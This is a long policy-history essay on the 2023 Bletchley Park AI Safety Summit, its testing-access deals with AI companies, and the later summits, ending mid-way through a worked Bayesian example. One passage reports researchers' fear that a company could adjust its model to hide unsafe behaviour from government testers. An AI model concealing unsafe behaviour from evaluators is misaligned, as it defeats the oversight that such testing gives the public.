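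The main uncertainty was about weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own computers, study its internal workings and alter it. Without them, a tester has to send questions to a model on the company's computers, where the company could in principle see the questions and answers. Officials also wondered whether they could move models to government hardware secure enough for questions about classified subjects, such as nuclear secrets.

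The government asked for the weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also thought that if they gave the weights to one government, others would ask, including undemocratic ones. Officials then concluded that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

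Perrigo, looking back for TIME, places this dispute in the weeks after the June speech and suggests that it ended quickly, but reports from the time suggest otherwise. On 29 September, Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023), relaying the Financial Times, reported that officials were still negotiating with OpenAI and DeepMind to examine the internal operations of their models. The developers worried about exposing trade secrets and attracting cyberattacks. DailyAI, a weaker source that also drew on the Financial Times, added that Anthropic was exploring access through an API, a channel that lets one computer program query another, while the government wanted a deeper look. Officials may have given up on the weights early and kept asking for something less, or the argument may have lasted longer than Perrigo's sources remembered. Either way, a month before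 the summit the two sides had not settled what Sunak had announced in June.

Under the eventual compromise, the government would test models on the companies' computers, and the companies would not keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. Some researchers had feared that a company able to see the tests might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. They could work around this limit by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the later AI Safety Institute, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

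According to TIME, officials concluded that it was much more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing access altogether. No law obliged the companies to share anything, so they could refuse the government's requests. Sunak had probably weakened his position by announcing the promise before anyone had agreed the terms, since a public breakdown in the talks would have embarrassed him just before his summit. It would have embarrassed the companies too, which may be why they kept talking.

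The refusal alone doesn't prove much about the balance of power between the companies and the government. The companies had a good security argument, because a second copy of the weights could also be stolen, and the officials said they hadn't needed the weights. The government also won a real concession on confidentiality, but only within limits that the companies set, and those limits had drawbacks. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI and society, says that evaluators who cannot see a model's training data will find it very hard to tell whether the model has unforeseen dangerous capabilities. Irving also accepted that some experiments were possible only inside the companies, and said he would ask for weights again if his team came to need them.

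### The choice of frontier AI

The June announcement had set a wider scope, but by 24 August the emphasis had moved to frontier AI. The UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* said the talks would seek international action "to advance safety at the frontier of AI technology". On 4 September ministers published five objectives, three of which named frontier AI: a shared understanding of its risks, a process for international collaboration on its safety, and measures that individual organisations should take. The other two were joint safety research and a showcase of AI's benefits.

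The UK government set out the summit's scope in its introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Within that category, it focused on the risks of misuse, such as someone getting help with a biological or cyber attack, and of losing control over advanced systems meant to align with human values. The scope could also include a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, but not most of the AI already used in banks, job applications and benefit offices.

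Most of the consultation came too late to affect this choice. Formal talks with other countries and "a number of frontier AI organisations" began on 4 September, the day the objectives came out. Donelan, back as technology secretary after leave, held a roundtable with civil society groups. The four official public events, with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society, ran from 11 to 25 October. The government counted 24 events in all, and hundreds of people took part. Participants broadly accepted the frontier risks but also raised deepfakes, discrimination and jobs, and some warned that complex rules would favour large technology companies over start-ups.

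People who advised ministers before September had a better chance of influencing the summit's scope. The government told the UK Parliament that the objectives built on "initial stakeholder consultation and evidence-gathering". Its summary of the consultations, which shares the main title *AI Safety Summit* with its 2023 introduction, does not identify those first stakeholders. Officials wrote in the summary that they had "engaged extensively with frontier AI companies", but did not name the companies or give dates.

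The government's definition of frontier AI is the best evidence that the companies shaped the summit's scope. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, the founders defined frontier models as large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Whoever drafted the government's definition had very probably read the Forum's, since it has the same two parts in almost the same words and officials acknowledged that they had built on definitions from civil society and companies.

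But officials also changed the Forum's wording to "match or exceed", which brought the best existing models into the summit's scope. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had complained in July that "frontier model" was a moving target that left existing models out of regulation. He was right about the Forum's definition, which covered only models more capable than the best existing ones and so excluded GPT-4. The broader definition suited the companies less well, but it made little practical difference to them because the summit was not going to impose rules on anyone. The government did not get the word "frontier" from the Forum, since it had already used the word on 7 June. Officials could have picked it up earlier from the companies or from the outside researchers who worked with them.

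Other people also contributed ideas. Eight outside experts reviewed the UK government's risk paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). They included Yoshua Bengio, William Isaac of Google DeepMind, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many claims about existential risk. The paper came out in October, when the summit's scope was already fixed. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, says that staff at the Carnegie Endowment, the American think tank he then led, argued for an international scientific panel and for testing models before release, and helped to sketch out an AI institute. If so, several of the summit's results had at least one source outside the industry. His account needs some caution, because he had an obvious interest in showing that his organisation mattered and he wrongly wrote that China,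 Brazil and India had signed the testing agreement.

The organisers justified the summit's scope by the seriousness of the risks it covered. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Clifford called misuse and loss of control the two biggest potential risks "for the global community", and made much the same forecast of stronger models as he gave to MPs.

The companies probably influenced how officials defined frontier AI. No published source shows that they asked for the summit to be about it, and Sunak had his own reasons to choose a subject that other international bodies had neglected. The choice did suit the companies in one way, because it made the attendance of executives such as Sam Altman essential, which it would not have been at a summit on biased hiring software.

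### The dispute over the focus

Many critics thought the organisers had focused on the wrong dangers. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts complained that speculative catastrophes were drawing attention away from present harms. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute and attended the summit, went further and said that industry had captured the conversation.

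Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, supported the summit but made a more careful version of the complaint. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that governments had once warned, in good faith, of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". They prepared for a catastrophe that never came and paid less attention to ordinary software flaws, which let criminals and hostile states steal data on a huge scale. He feared that a focus on existential risk might likewise divert effort from AI's present dangers.

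The organisers replied in the introduction to the summit that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation. They thought existing processes could deal with these problems better, and named the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process. In Britain, the white paper covered the same problems. The summit was meant to complement this work.

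This is a decent answer on diplomacy, since the other bodies existed and none of them specialised in extreme risks. It is weaker on domestic policy, because the white paper offered principles without legal force, and pointing to it would not have reassured anyone who thought present harms needed new law. It also doesn't meet Martin's objection about limited time and attention, since a prime minister can host only so many summits.

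Kak told Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, that the organisers appeared to have added nearer-term risks to the summit's focus late in the process, a change she welcomed. The industry was also divided. Meta sent Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, who argued for optimism, according to Martin.

### Sunak's own reasons

Sunak gave his fullest explanation on 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. In the text published by the UK Government, he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and could help terrorists and fraudsters. He said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen.

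Sunak argued for acting anyway, partly because of what was at stake and partly because so many of the technology's biggest developers were warning of these risks. Leaders, he said, had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". None of his other public statements ties his policy so directly to the companies' advocacy. But he made this one in October, more than four months after he announced the summit, when he had a decision to defend, so it may not reflect what persuaded him in May.

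Sunak then argued that the country should not depend on AI developers "marking their own homework". Only the companies were testing the safety of their models, he said, but they were competing to build the best ones quickly, and even they did not always understand what the models might become capable of. He also said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He therefore announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

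Sunak did not propose a law. Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", partly because ministers believed in innovation and partly because they could not write sensible rules for something they did not yet understand. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that Sunak had said firms should not mark their own homework but seemed content to let them carry on. The objection is fair, because nothing obliged a company to act on what the testers found. His position is coherent if testing was a first step towards rules, but he did not promise that rules would follow.

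He also argued that a country that led in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. He said Britain was well placed to create the institute because the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", so by his own account the plan to stop relying on the companies depended on their goodwill.

### What the summit produced

Governments and companies met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Four results mattered most, apart from an agreement to hold further summits.

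| Result | Who agreed to it | Whether it needed the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | No |
| Statement on safety testing | Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies | Yes |
| AI Safety Institute | The British government | Not to create it, but yes to test unreleased models |
| "State of the Science" report | The countries at the summit; Britain commissioned it | No |

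The signatories of the Declaration, including China and the United States, recognised both short-term and longer-term risks from AI and promised to work together on them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* also says that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. No company signed it or was required to.

Sunak took the idea for the scientific report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the world's governments. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the work, according to the UK government's *State of the Science Report* (2023), and the participating countries agreed to support it.

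Only the testing statement, published in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), required the companies' consent on the day. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI joined ten countries and the European Union in recognising the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. China did not take part. The participants accepted that developers should assess models before and after release, and that governments had a growing role in making sure that outsiders test them too. Governments were responsible for most of the specific plans, such as investing in testing and sharing results. The companies did not promise to hand over any particular model by any particular date, and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding.

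Sunak was more enthusiastic. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called it a "landmark agreement" and welcomed the companies' decision to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had. Perrigo, who was at Bletchley, pointed out that Sunak did not explain how, if at all, this differed from the promise of 12 June, or whether it included model weights. The clearest difference was that seven more companies and ten other governments had now endorsed the principle of outside testing.

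In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill wrote that two weeks earlier these results would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible, though he called their focus relatively limited. Hassabis and Amodei both endorsed the new institute on the closing day. Amodei said governments' ability to measure what models can do was critical to managing the risks.

The companies were slower to provide the models. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported in 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, its most powerful model at the time, without allowing time for British testing. Anthropic's Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Access had improved by January 2025. TIME reported that the institute had tested at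 least three frontier models before their release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported working with the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, to find weaknesses in their safeguards. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that British officials had described developers giving them "deep system access". Such access sounds closer to what the government had wanted in summer 2023, and the companies were still providing it voluntarily.

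## Why other governments hosted further summits

The countries at Bletchley agreed to meet again. Governments have since held summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Geneva is due to follow in June 2027. No published source shows an AI company asking a government to host any of them. The hosts have mostly cited national standing, investment and influence over international rules as their reasons. From Paris onwards, safety was a much smaller part of the summits than it had been at Bletchley.

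### How one summit became several

By early September 2023, British officials had more than a single meeting in mind. One of the five objectives they published on 4 September was "a forward process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety", according to the UK government's chair's statement after the summit. That could have meant working groups of officials, but by October the plan was firmer. On 19 October, Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report on a draft communiqué that Britain had sent to those attending. The Edge Singapore, covering what appears to be the same draft, cited an unnamed person familiar with the discussions as saying that Britain was aiming for follow-up meetings every six months.

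Opening the summit on 1 November, Donelan said that South Korea would host another in six months and France would host one in a year. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), published the same day, described a smaller role for Korea, which would "co-host a mini virtual summit" before France held the next in-person summit. On 2 November Sunak said that Bletchley would be "the first of a series of international safety summits".

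Donelan made her announcement before the delegates had started talking, and the French and Korean governments had statements ready for the press release, so officials must have agreed on the hosts beforehand. It is not publicly known who negotiated this, or whether Britain approached the two governments or they volunteered. Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, who led the preparations, are the obvious candidates. ChinaTalk calls Clifford Sunak's "sherpa", meaning a leader's personal representative in summit talks, but neither ChinaTalk nor TIME says he arranged the later hosts.

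Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thought South Korea and France were credible choices because they defended international rules. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, he also noted that France had one of the few potentially world-leading AI companies, Mistral AI, which had raised $113 million in its first month. He wrote that Britain had been largely free to fit the agenda to its national goals and that the next two hosts would have the same opportunity, which both later took.

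The agreement mattered even though it wasn't binding. In his reflections for the Blavatnik School of Government, Ciaran Martin argued that bureaucracies, including big technology companies, need deadlines to produce anything. Governments set such a deadline at the next summit, in Seoul, where they got companies to promise to present their risk management plans at the Paris summit, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). Leaving work for the next summit made the series harder to abandon.

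But the series had no permanent staff, membership or budget. Velasco and her co-authors called it an "improvised sequence" that relied heavily on each host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly. Each further summit needed a new government willing to host it, and each new host changed the name.

| Summit | Date | Name | Time since the last one | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | | Risks from frontier AI |
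| Seoul | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | About 7 months | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris | February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 9 months | Innovation, economic opportunity, work and culture |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 12 months | Inclusion, development and the uses of AI |
| Geneva | June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | 16 months | Innovation and trust |

The gap has grown at every handover, so the series has survived at a much slower pace than the six-monthly meetings Britain wanted.

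### Seoul

South Korea was unusually open about what it hoped to gain. A week after Bletchley, its Ministry of Science and ICT published *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), which led with the country's "position as a powerhouse in AI and digital technology" and its prospects of leading the global discussion of AI norms. The ministry listed as an achievement that Korea, as the next co-host, had given the opening and closing statements at the ministers' meeting, and said that many countries had then asked for talks. Korean delegates explained in bilateral meetings that they wanted minimal regulation, so as not to hold back the industry. They also asked for support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo.

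Korea took AI safety seriously. Its science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, spoke of a heavy responsibility and said his ministry would look at safety testing and AI safety research institutes. President Yoon Suk Yeol supported an international AI organisation under the United Nations. But a government that wants a reputation for setting international rules also has a reason to host whichever summit is discussing them, and in late 2023 that summit was about frontier AI.

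The word "safety" was dropped from the title when the summit moved from Bletchley to Seoul, though safety remained first on the agenda. In the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), Lee hoped for cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion", with inclusion meaning that the technology's benefits would be shared more equally. The mini virtual summit had also grown into an online session for leaders on the first day and a meeting of ministers in Seoul on the second.

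The Seoul summit is poor evidence that the series could survive without Britain, because Britain was still running half of the event. Sunak and Yoon chaired the leaders' session together, and Donelan co-hosted the ministers' session. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, and Imran Shafi, a senior official in Donelan's department, led the British preparations. The organisers invited some industry leaders to report on how they were keeping the safety commitments they had made at Bletchley. This was not especially comfortable for the companies, since other people would be judging their progress, and their cooperation is not evidence that they had asked for a second summit.

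### Paris

France accepted the Bletchley summit as a meeting about risk. In the British press release of 1 November 2023, a spokesperson for the French presidency welcomed joint work to "analyse, understand and respond to the risks that certain Frontier AI models could cause". Fifteen months later, President Emmanuel Macron's government held the AI Action Summit, which had several tracks, including one on the future of work and another on innovation and culture.

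Shortly before the Paris meeting, Velasco and colleagues thought the wider scope might bring in more people. They also worried that it would replace a small group of advanced AI developers with a much larger group of technology companies, and draw the series into broader disputes such as how to govern social media. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had signed the pause letter, was harsher after the meeting. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, he wrote that discussions of risk "were not so much deprioritised as excised". Groups that wanted to present companies' safety plans had to do so in hotels around the city. He works on extreme risks, so he was likely to be disappointed, but the summit's change of name and its programme support his account.

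Ó hÉigeartaigh describes France as focusing instead on innovation and economic opportunity, and Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. France also had Mistral to promote. Frank had noted in 2023 that European governments had long wanted a technology champion of their own and now had one. These interests did not depend on whether anyone in the French government believed what the three chief executives had told Sunak.

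The United States also played down safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the US government insisted the summit's statement should not mention existential risk. Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had not come to talk about AI safety. But the French had planned their broad programme before Vance spoke, so American pressure is at most part of the explanation. Britain, which had started the series, refused to sign the final statement, partly because it did not properly address the harder questions about national security.

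### New Delhi

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, co-chaired the Paris summit with Macron and offered there to host the next one. His government presented the AI Impact Summit as the first of the series in the Global South and emphasised wider access to AI and its use in development. At the summit Modi set out a vision of ethical and inclusive AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. India had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risk in 2023, but it did not advertise its own summit as being about that subject.

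India's decision to host is better evidence than South Korea's or France's that governments valued the summit for reasons other than the 2023 warnings, because Modi volunteered after France had changed the subject from frontier safety. South Korea and France had agreed to host before that change.

By then, some of the people most concerned about extreme risks no longer looked to the summits to address them. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against steering the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals. He thought that combining extreme risk, faster AI development and social inclusion in one meeting would produce weak results on all three, and he wanted separate, narrower talks on security. A few weeks earlier, Velasco and colleagues had recommended nearly the opposite, that the summits keep their focus on the most advanced AI and cover everything else in a second track.

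### Geneva

The Swiss government announced on 25 June 2025, eight months before the Indian summit, that it intended to host a summit in 2027 (*Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). In January 2026 its *AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that the preparations were complete, that Swiss officials had worked closely with India on them, and that outside contributors would cover part of the cost. President Guy Parmelin announced the decision to host in New Delhi on 19 February, and Modi confirmed it. The United Arab Emirates is a partner for the Geneva summit and will host the 2028 summit.

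This handover is more orderly than the earlier ones. It resembles the "troika" that Velasco and colleagues had proposed, in which the past, present and next hosts plan together, though there is no evidence that the governments got the idea from them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, had already described the summits as having moved from ad hoc gatherings to a "more structured, recurring process". Even so, a country still becomes the next host by volunteering and getting the current host's agreement.

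According to the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026), hosting the 2027 summit would strengthen Switzerland's position in digital policy, support a rules-based international order, and consolidate the country's role as a centre for research and innovation. It would give the international organisations in Geneva a chance to promote international law and fundamental rights in AI. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that Parmelin also argued that smaller countries should organise so that a few major powers do not control how the world governs AI.

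cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the summit, wanted it first to show off Switzerland's appeal to AI companies and then to advance international cooperation. He wanted to keep regulation to a minimum. He was speaking days after several heads of global technology companies had called for AI development to slow down. In Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), he welcomed the companies' caution but said he didn't want to choke off innovation, and their warning did not visibly change his plans.

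The 2027 Geneva summit has a small budget of about six million Swiss francs. It will mainly invite ministers, and Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* says that the government left out a leaders' meeting to save money. The government is also seeking private contributions, but Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that sponsors will not be allowed undue influence. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

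Safety may regain some prominence at the Geneva summit, and the documented pressure for that comes from Swiss politicians. Members of every group in the lower house of the Swiss parliament have asked the government to focus the summit on extreme risks and to aim for results that others can verify, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. One of them, the Green MP Gerhard Andrey, writes in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept their motion. Andrey is promoting his own proposal, so he may be overstating ministers' enthusiasm.

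### Whether companies pushed for the series

The memo by Velasco and colleagues is the closest thing to industry support for continuing the summits. Two of its thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind, and another, de Zoete, had helped to prepare the Seoul summit for the British government. The memo recommended annual summits focused on advanced AI, with the leading AI companies taking part in the core group, possibly as observers. That would have suited Google DeepMind quite well. But the memo states that its authors did not necessarily agree with every recommendation, and the involvement of two employees does not show that the company lobbied for more summits.

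Dario Amodei's criticism of the Paris summit and his talks with Britain's technology secretary were about what the summits should discuss, not whether to hold them. He evidently wanted them to do more about safety, but the next two hosts did not make safety their main theme. There is no sign that any company tried to stop a summit.

Any lobbying in Seoul, Paris, New Delhi or Bern could easily have gone unrecorded, as much of it probably did in London. Companies can also influence a summit without lobbying, because a government that hosts one partly to attract AI companies will tend to avoid themes that might put them off. This might help explain why innovation became so much more prominent, but it has little to do with the warnings about extinction that the companies' leaders had endorsed in 2023.

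### What the later hosts inherited

The companies' warnings may have been necessary to start the summits, but the later history suggests they were less necessary to keep them going. Korea wanted recognition as an AI power, France wanted investment, India wanted a larger role for developing countries, and Switzerland wanted to confirm Geneva's place in diplomacy. These motives would have existed even if no chief executive had ever mentioned extinction. Official explanations are imperfect evidence of motive, since ministries reporting to their own public tend to stress what the country gained. But the summits' changes of theme support the same conclusion and are harder to dismiss as publicity.

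However, none of the four governments started the series. They took over an event that already had a reputation from Bletchley. The Korean ministry's report on Bletchley's success lists Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Kamala Harris and the UN secretary-general among those present. A country seeking prestige could gain more from hosting the successor to that meeting than from starting a new conference. Velasco and colleagues also credit the early summits' success partly to their focus on advanced AI and to hosts who knew the subject. So if the companies' advocacy helped bring about Bletchley, it also indirectly helped create the summit series that France and India later used for other purposes.

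That indirect contribution weakens with each new host. It is strongest for Korea and France, which agreed in the autumn of 2023 to host summits as part of the Bletchley package. For India and Switzerland, the existence of a well-known summit mattered more than Britain's stated reasons for calling the first one.

On 9 November 2026 Macron held a separate meeting on the risks of advanced AI, outside the summit series and seven months before the Geneva summit. It brought together about fifty leaders, company heads, researchers and experts, in Paris and online, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Those four signed the resulting Paris Call, promising ways to shut models down. The French safety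 group CeSIA said the call was too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The meeting was much closer to Bletchley's subject than the summit Macron had hosted in 2025.

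## Would the summits have happened without the companies' advocacy?

Governments would very probably have held some international summit on AI by the end of 2024 even if no AI company had asked them to act. A summit on the safety of frontier AI would have been much less certain, and the series that began at Bletchley less certain still, because each later summit depended on the one before it.

### Three outcomes, and how much advocacy to remove

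The companies' advocacy was a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. That depends on which outcome is meant and how much of the advocacy one imagines removing.

The least demanding outcome is that some international AI summit takes place by the end of 2024. Under a loose definition, this had already happened. The ITU has run an "AI for Good" summit in Geneva since 2017. In February 2023, three months before the Downing Street meeting, the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit in The Hague on military uses of AI, where some sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. A stricter definition counts only meetings where ministers or leaders from many countries discuss AI in general.

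A summit mainly about the dangers of frontier AI is harder to bring about, and the hardest outcome to bring about is the actual series of government summits at Bletchley and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

One version of this counterfactual removes only the private meetings. Sunak never meets the three chief executives, but Altman still testifies to the Senate, OpenAI still publishes its post on superintelligence, and all three men still sign the extinction statement. The other version also removes everything the companies said in public to persuade governments. Hinton, Bengio and many other academics still sign the extinction statement, but no chief executive does.

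In both versions, the companies still release ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, tell investors that they intend to build artificial general intelligence, and accept government invitations. None of that is advocacy. People who say that the companies "caused" the summit often mean that the products did, and the products would have alarmed politicians whatever Altman told them.

It is harder to imagine the companies doing no advocacy at all. Reporters and senators would have asked them about the dangers, and a chief executive who refused to answer might have worried people more than one who answered. The pause letter also quoted OpenAI, so the outsiders' warnings would have read a little differently.

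### The case for each explanation

The case for the companies rests mainly on timing. In March 2023 the white paper mentioned existential risk once, in a box. By early June Sunak was calling a global summit and citing a warning about extinction. In between, he had spent an evening with three AI company leaders, two days after OpenAI published its proposal for an international agency. His speech at London Tech Week on 12 June also suggests that the warnings mattered to him. In a passage quoted by TIME, he said "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all", and that leading on AI therefore meant leading on AI safety. He said this five days after announcing the summit, so it is better evidence of his reasons than the similar argument he made at the Royal Society in October.

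A warning about a product is also unusually persuasive when it comes from the person selling it, since it seems to go against his interest. But "pioneers" describes Hinton at least as well as it describes Altman, and Sunak could have taken the warning seriously without anyone suggesting a summit to him.

Others credit Sunak, who they say wanted a global role for Britain and would have taken up AI anyway. British governments had wanted to lead on AI for years. Ritchie and colleagues quote Theresa May's 2017 industrial strategy, which promised to "lead the world in safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence", and Boris Johnson told the United Nations in 2019 that Britain was already a global leader in ethical technology. The same historians note that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight, none of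 which a country needs to host other governments.

A summit also suited Sunak because he did not want to legislate. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, confirmed during the summit that the government planned no AI bill for the coming session of Parliament. Someone also had to keep pushing for the event. Six days before it opened, Gill noted that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had still not confirmed she would attend.

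May and Johnson had the same national ambition as Sunak but called no summit, even though the Lords had proposed one to May's government. That ambition may have been necessary, but something else must have changed by 2023.

Independent scientists and advisers are a third possible cause. Hinton met ministers on 10 and 18 May, Clifford was advising Sunak throughout, and officials had put existential risk into the white paper before the three chief executives came to Downing Street together. The argument that advanced AI might be catastrophic is older than any of the three companies. It would also have lost little without their advocacy, since Hinton would still have left Google and Bengio would still have signed the pause letter. But nobody has shown that any of these people asked for a summit. Academics had also been making the argument since at least 2014 without moving a prime minister to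 act on it, so this explanation, too, depends on something that was new in 2023.

By early 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, which made it the fastest-growing app in history, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Within seven months of its release, the White House had summoned the heads of AI companies, the G7 had started a process on generative AI, and the European Parliament had rewritten part of a major bill. It is simpler to suppose that all these governments were reacting to the same technology than that each was persuaded separately.

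This is the best explanation of why 2023 was the year, but it accounts less well for Bletchley's subject. A politician who had just tried ChatGPT had obvious reasons to worry about jobs, cheating in schools and fake news, but somebody had to make the further argument that its successors might kill people. The companies were also talking to Washington and Brussels that spring, so those governments' reactions do not show what would have happened if the companies had kept quiet.

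### Process tracing

Nobody can rerun 2023 without the companies' advocacy, and there is only one Bletchley summit to study. Political scientists who want to explain a single event often use process tracing, which Collier defines in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) as "the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence". They work out what evidence each explanation would have left and then look for it. Collier describes four kinds of test, adapted from Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett.

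A hoop test looks for something that must be true if an explanation is right. Failing the test rules the explanation out, but passing it only keeps the explanation in contention. For example, a murder suspect who was in another country on the night of the killing is innocent, but one who was in town is only one of many people who were. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would strongly support an explanation but needn't be present for it to be right. A suspect found standing over the body with a smoking gun is very probably guilty, but the lack of a gun does little to clear him because most murderers are not caught that way.

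Collier calls weak evidence in either direction a straw in the wind. A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the rest, and nothing published about the summit comes close to that. He also cautions against treating the categories rigidly, because the same fact can be a straw in the wind or a smoking gun depending on what else investigators know.

| Explanation | What must be true (hoop) | Is it? | What would nearly prove it (smoking gun) | Has it surfaced? |
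|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies | One of them reached Sunak before he decided | Yes | A dated message or minute in which a company proposes the summit and officials take it up | No |
| Sunak's ambition | He wanted an international role on AI before 24 May | Very probably | A Downing Street plan for a summit that predates his talks with the companies | No |
| Scientists and advisers | One of them reached ministers before the decision | Yes | A memo from one of them that proposes the summit | No |
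| ChatGPT | Other governments turned to AI at about the same time | Yes | A similar summit called by a government that the companies had not lobbied | No |

The evidence is consistent with all four explanations but doesn't confirm any of them. The timing does rule out some narrower claims, because the published extinction statement came too late to prompt the Downing Street meeting, and the Tony Blair Institute's published June report came too late to prompt the summit announcement.

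The lack of direct evidence that the companies prompted the summit is only weak evidence that they didn't, because little of their contact with Downing Street is public. A similar lack of evidence counts for more against the think tanks, which have reason to advertise their influence. No other government called a global summit on AI in general that spring, and none could have done so in secret. This is some evidence against the idea that ChatGPT prompted the summit. But Sunak may have pre-empted other governments, since a second country had little reason to announce a rival summit once he had claimed the idea on 7 June.

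The claim that Sunak would have become interested in the subject anyway is also hard to support, because there is no record of his views on extreme AI risk from before a company could have influenced them. The earliest sign of his interest in the dangers of frontier AI is the register's entry for his April talk with DeepMind.

The remaining evidence is weak. Ritchie and colleagues' account gives more weight to the companies' role, while TIME's gives more weight to Sunak's. Several weak clues can add up to a strong case if they come from separate sources, but both accounts may rely on the same few people who talked to reporters in 2024 and 2025.

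The four explanations are also compatible. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can overlap or even include each other, and says the tests are much more useful when investigators allow for this. A plausible history of the summit uses all four: ChatGPT made AI an urgent issue, scientists made fear of it respectable, the companies confirmed that fear, and Sunak saw an opportunity for Britain. It then matters which of these could be removed without changing the result.

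### A worked example with made-up numbers

Some process tracers put numbers on their judgements with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The example here uses illustrative probabilities, which nobody has measured, to show how much one piece of evidence can support an argument.

On the evening of 24 May, the companies may have proposed a summit that Downing Street had not yet planned, or Downing Street may already have planned it when they arrived. If we assume for simplicity that one of these accounts is true, we can start by giving each a 50 per cent probability.

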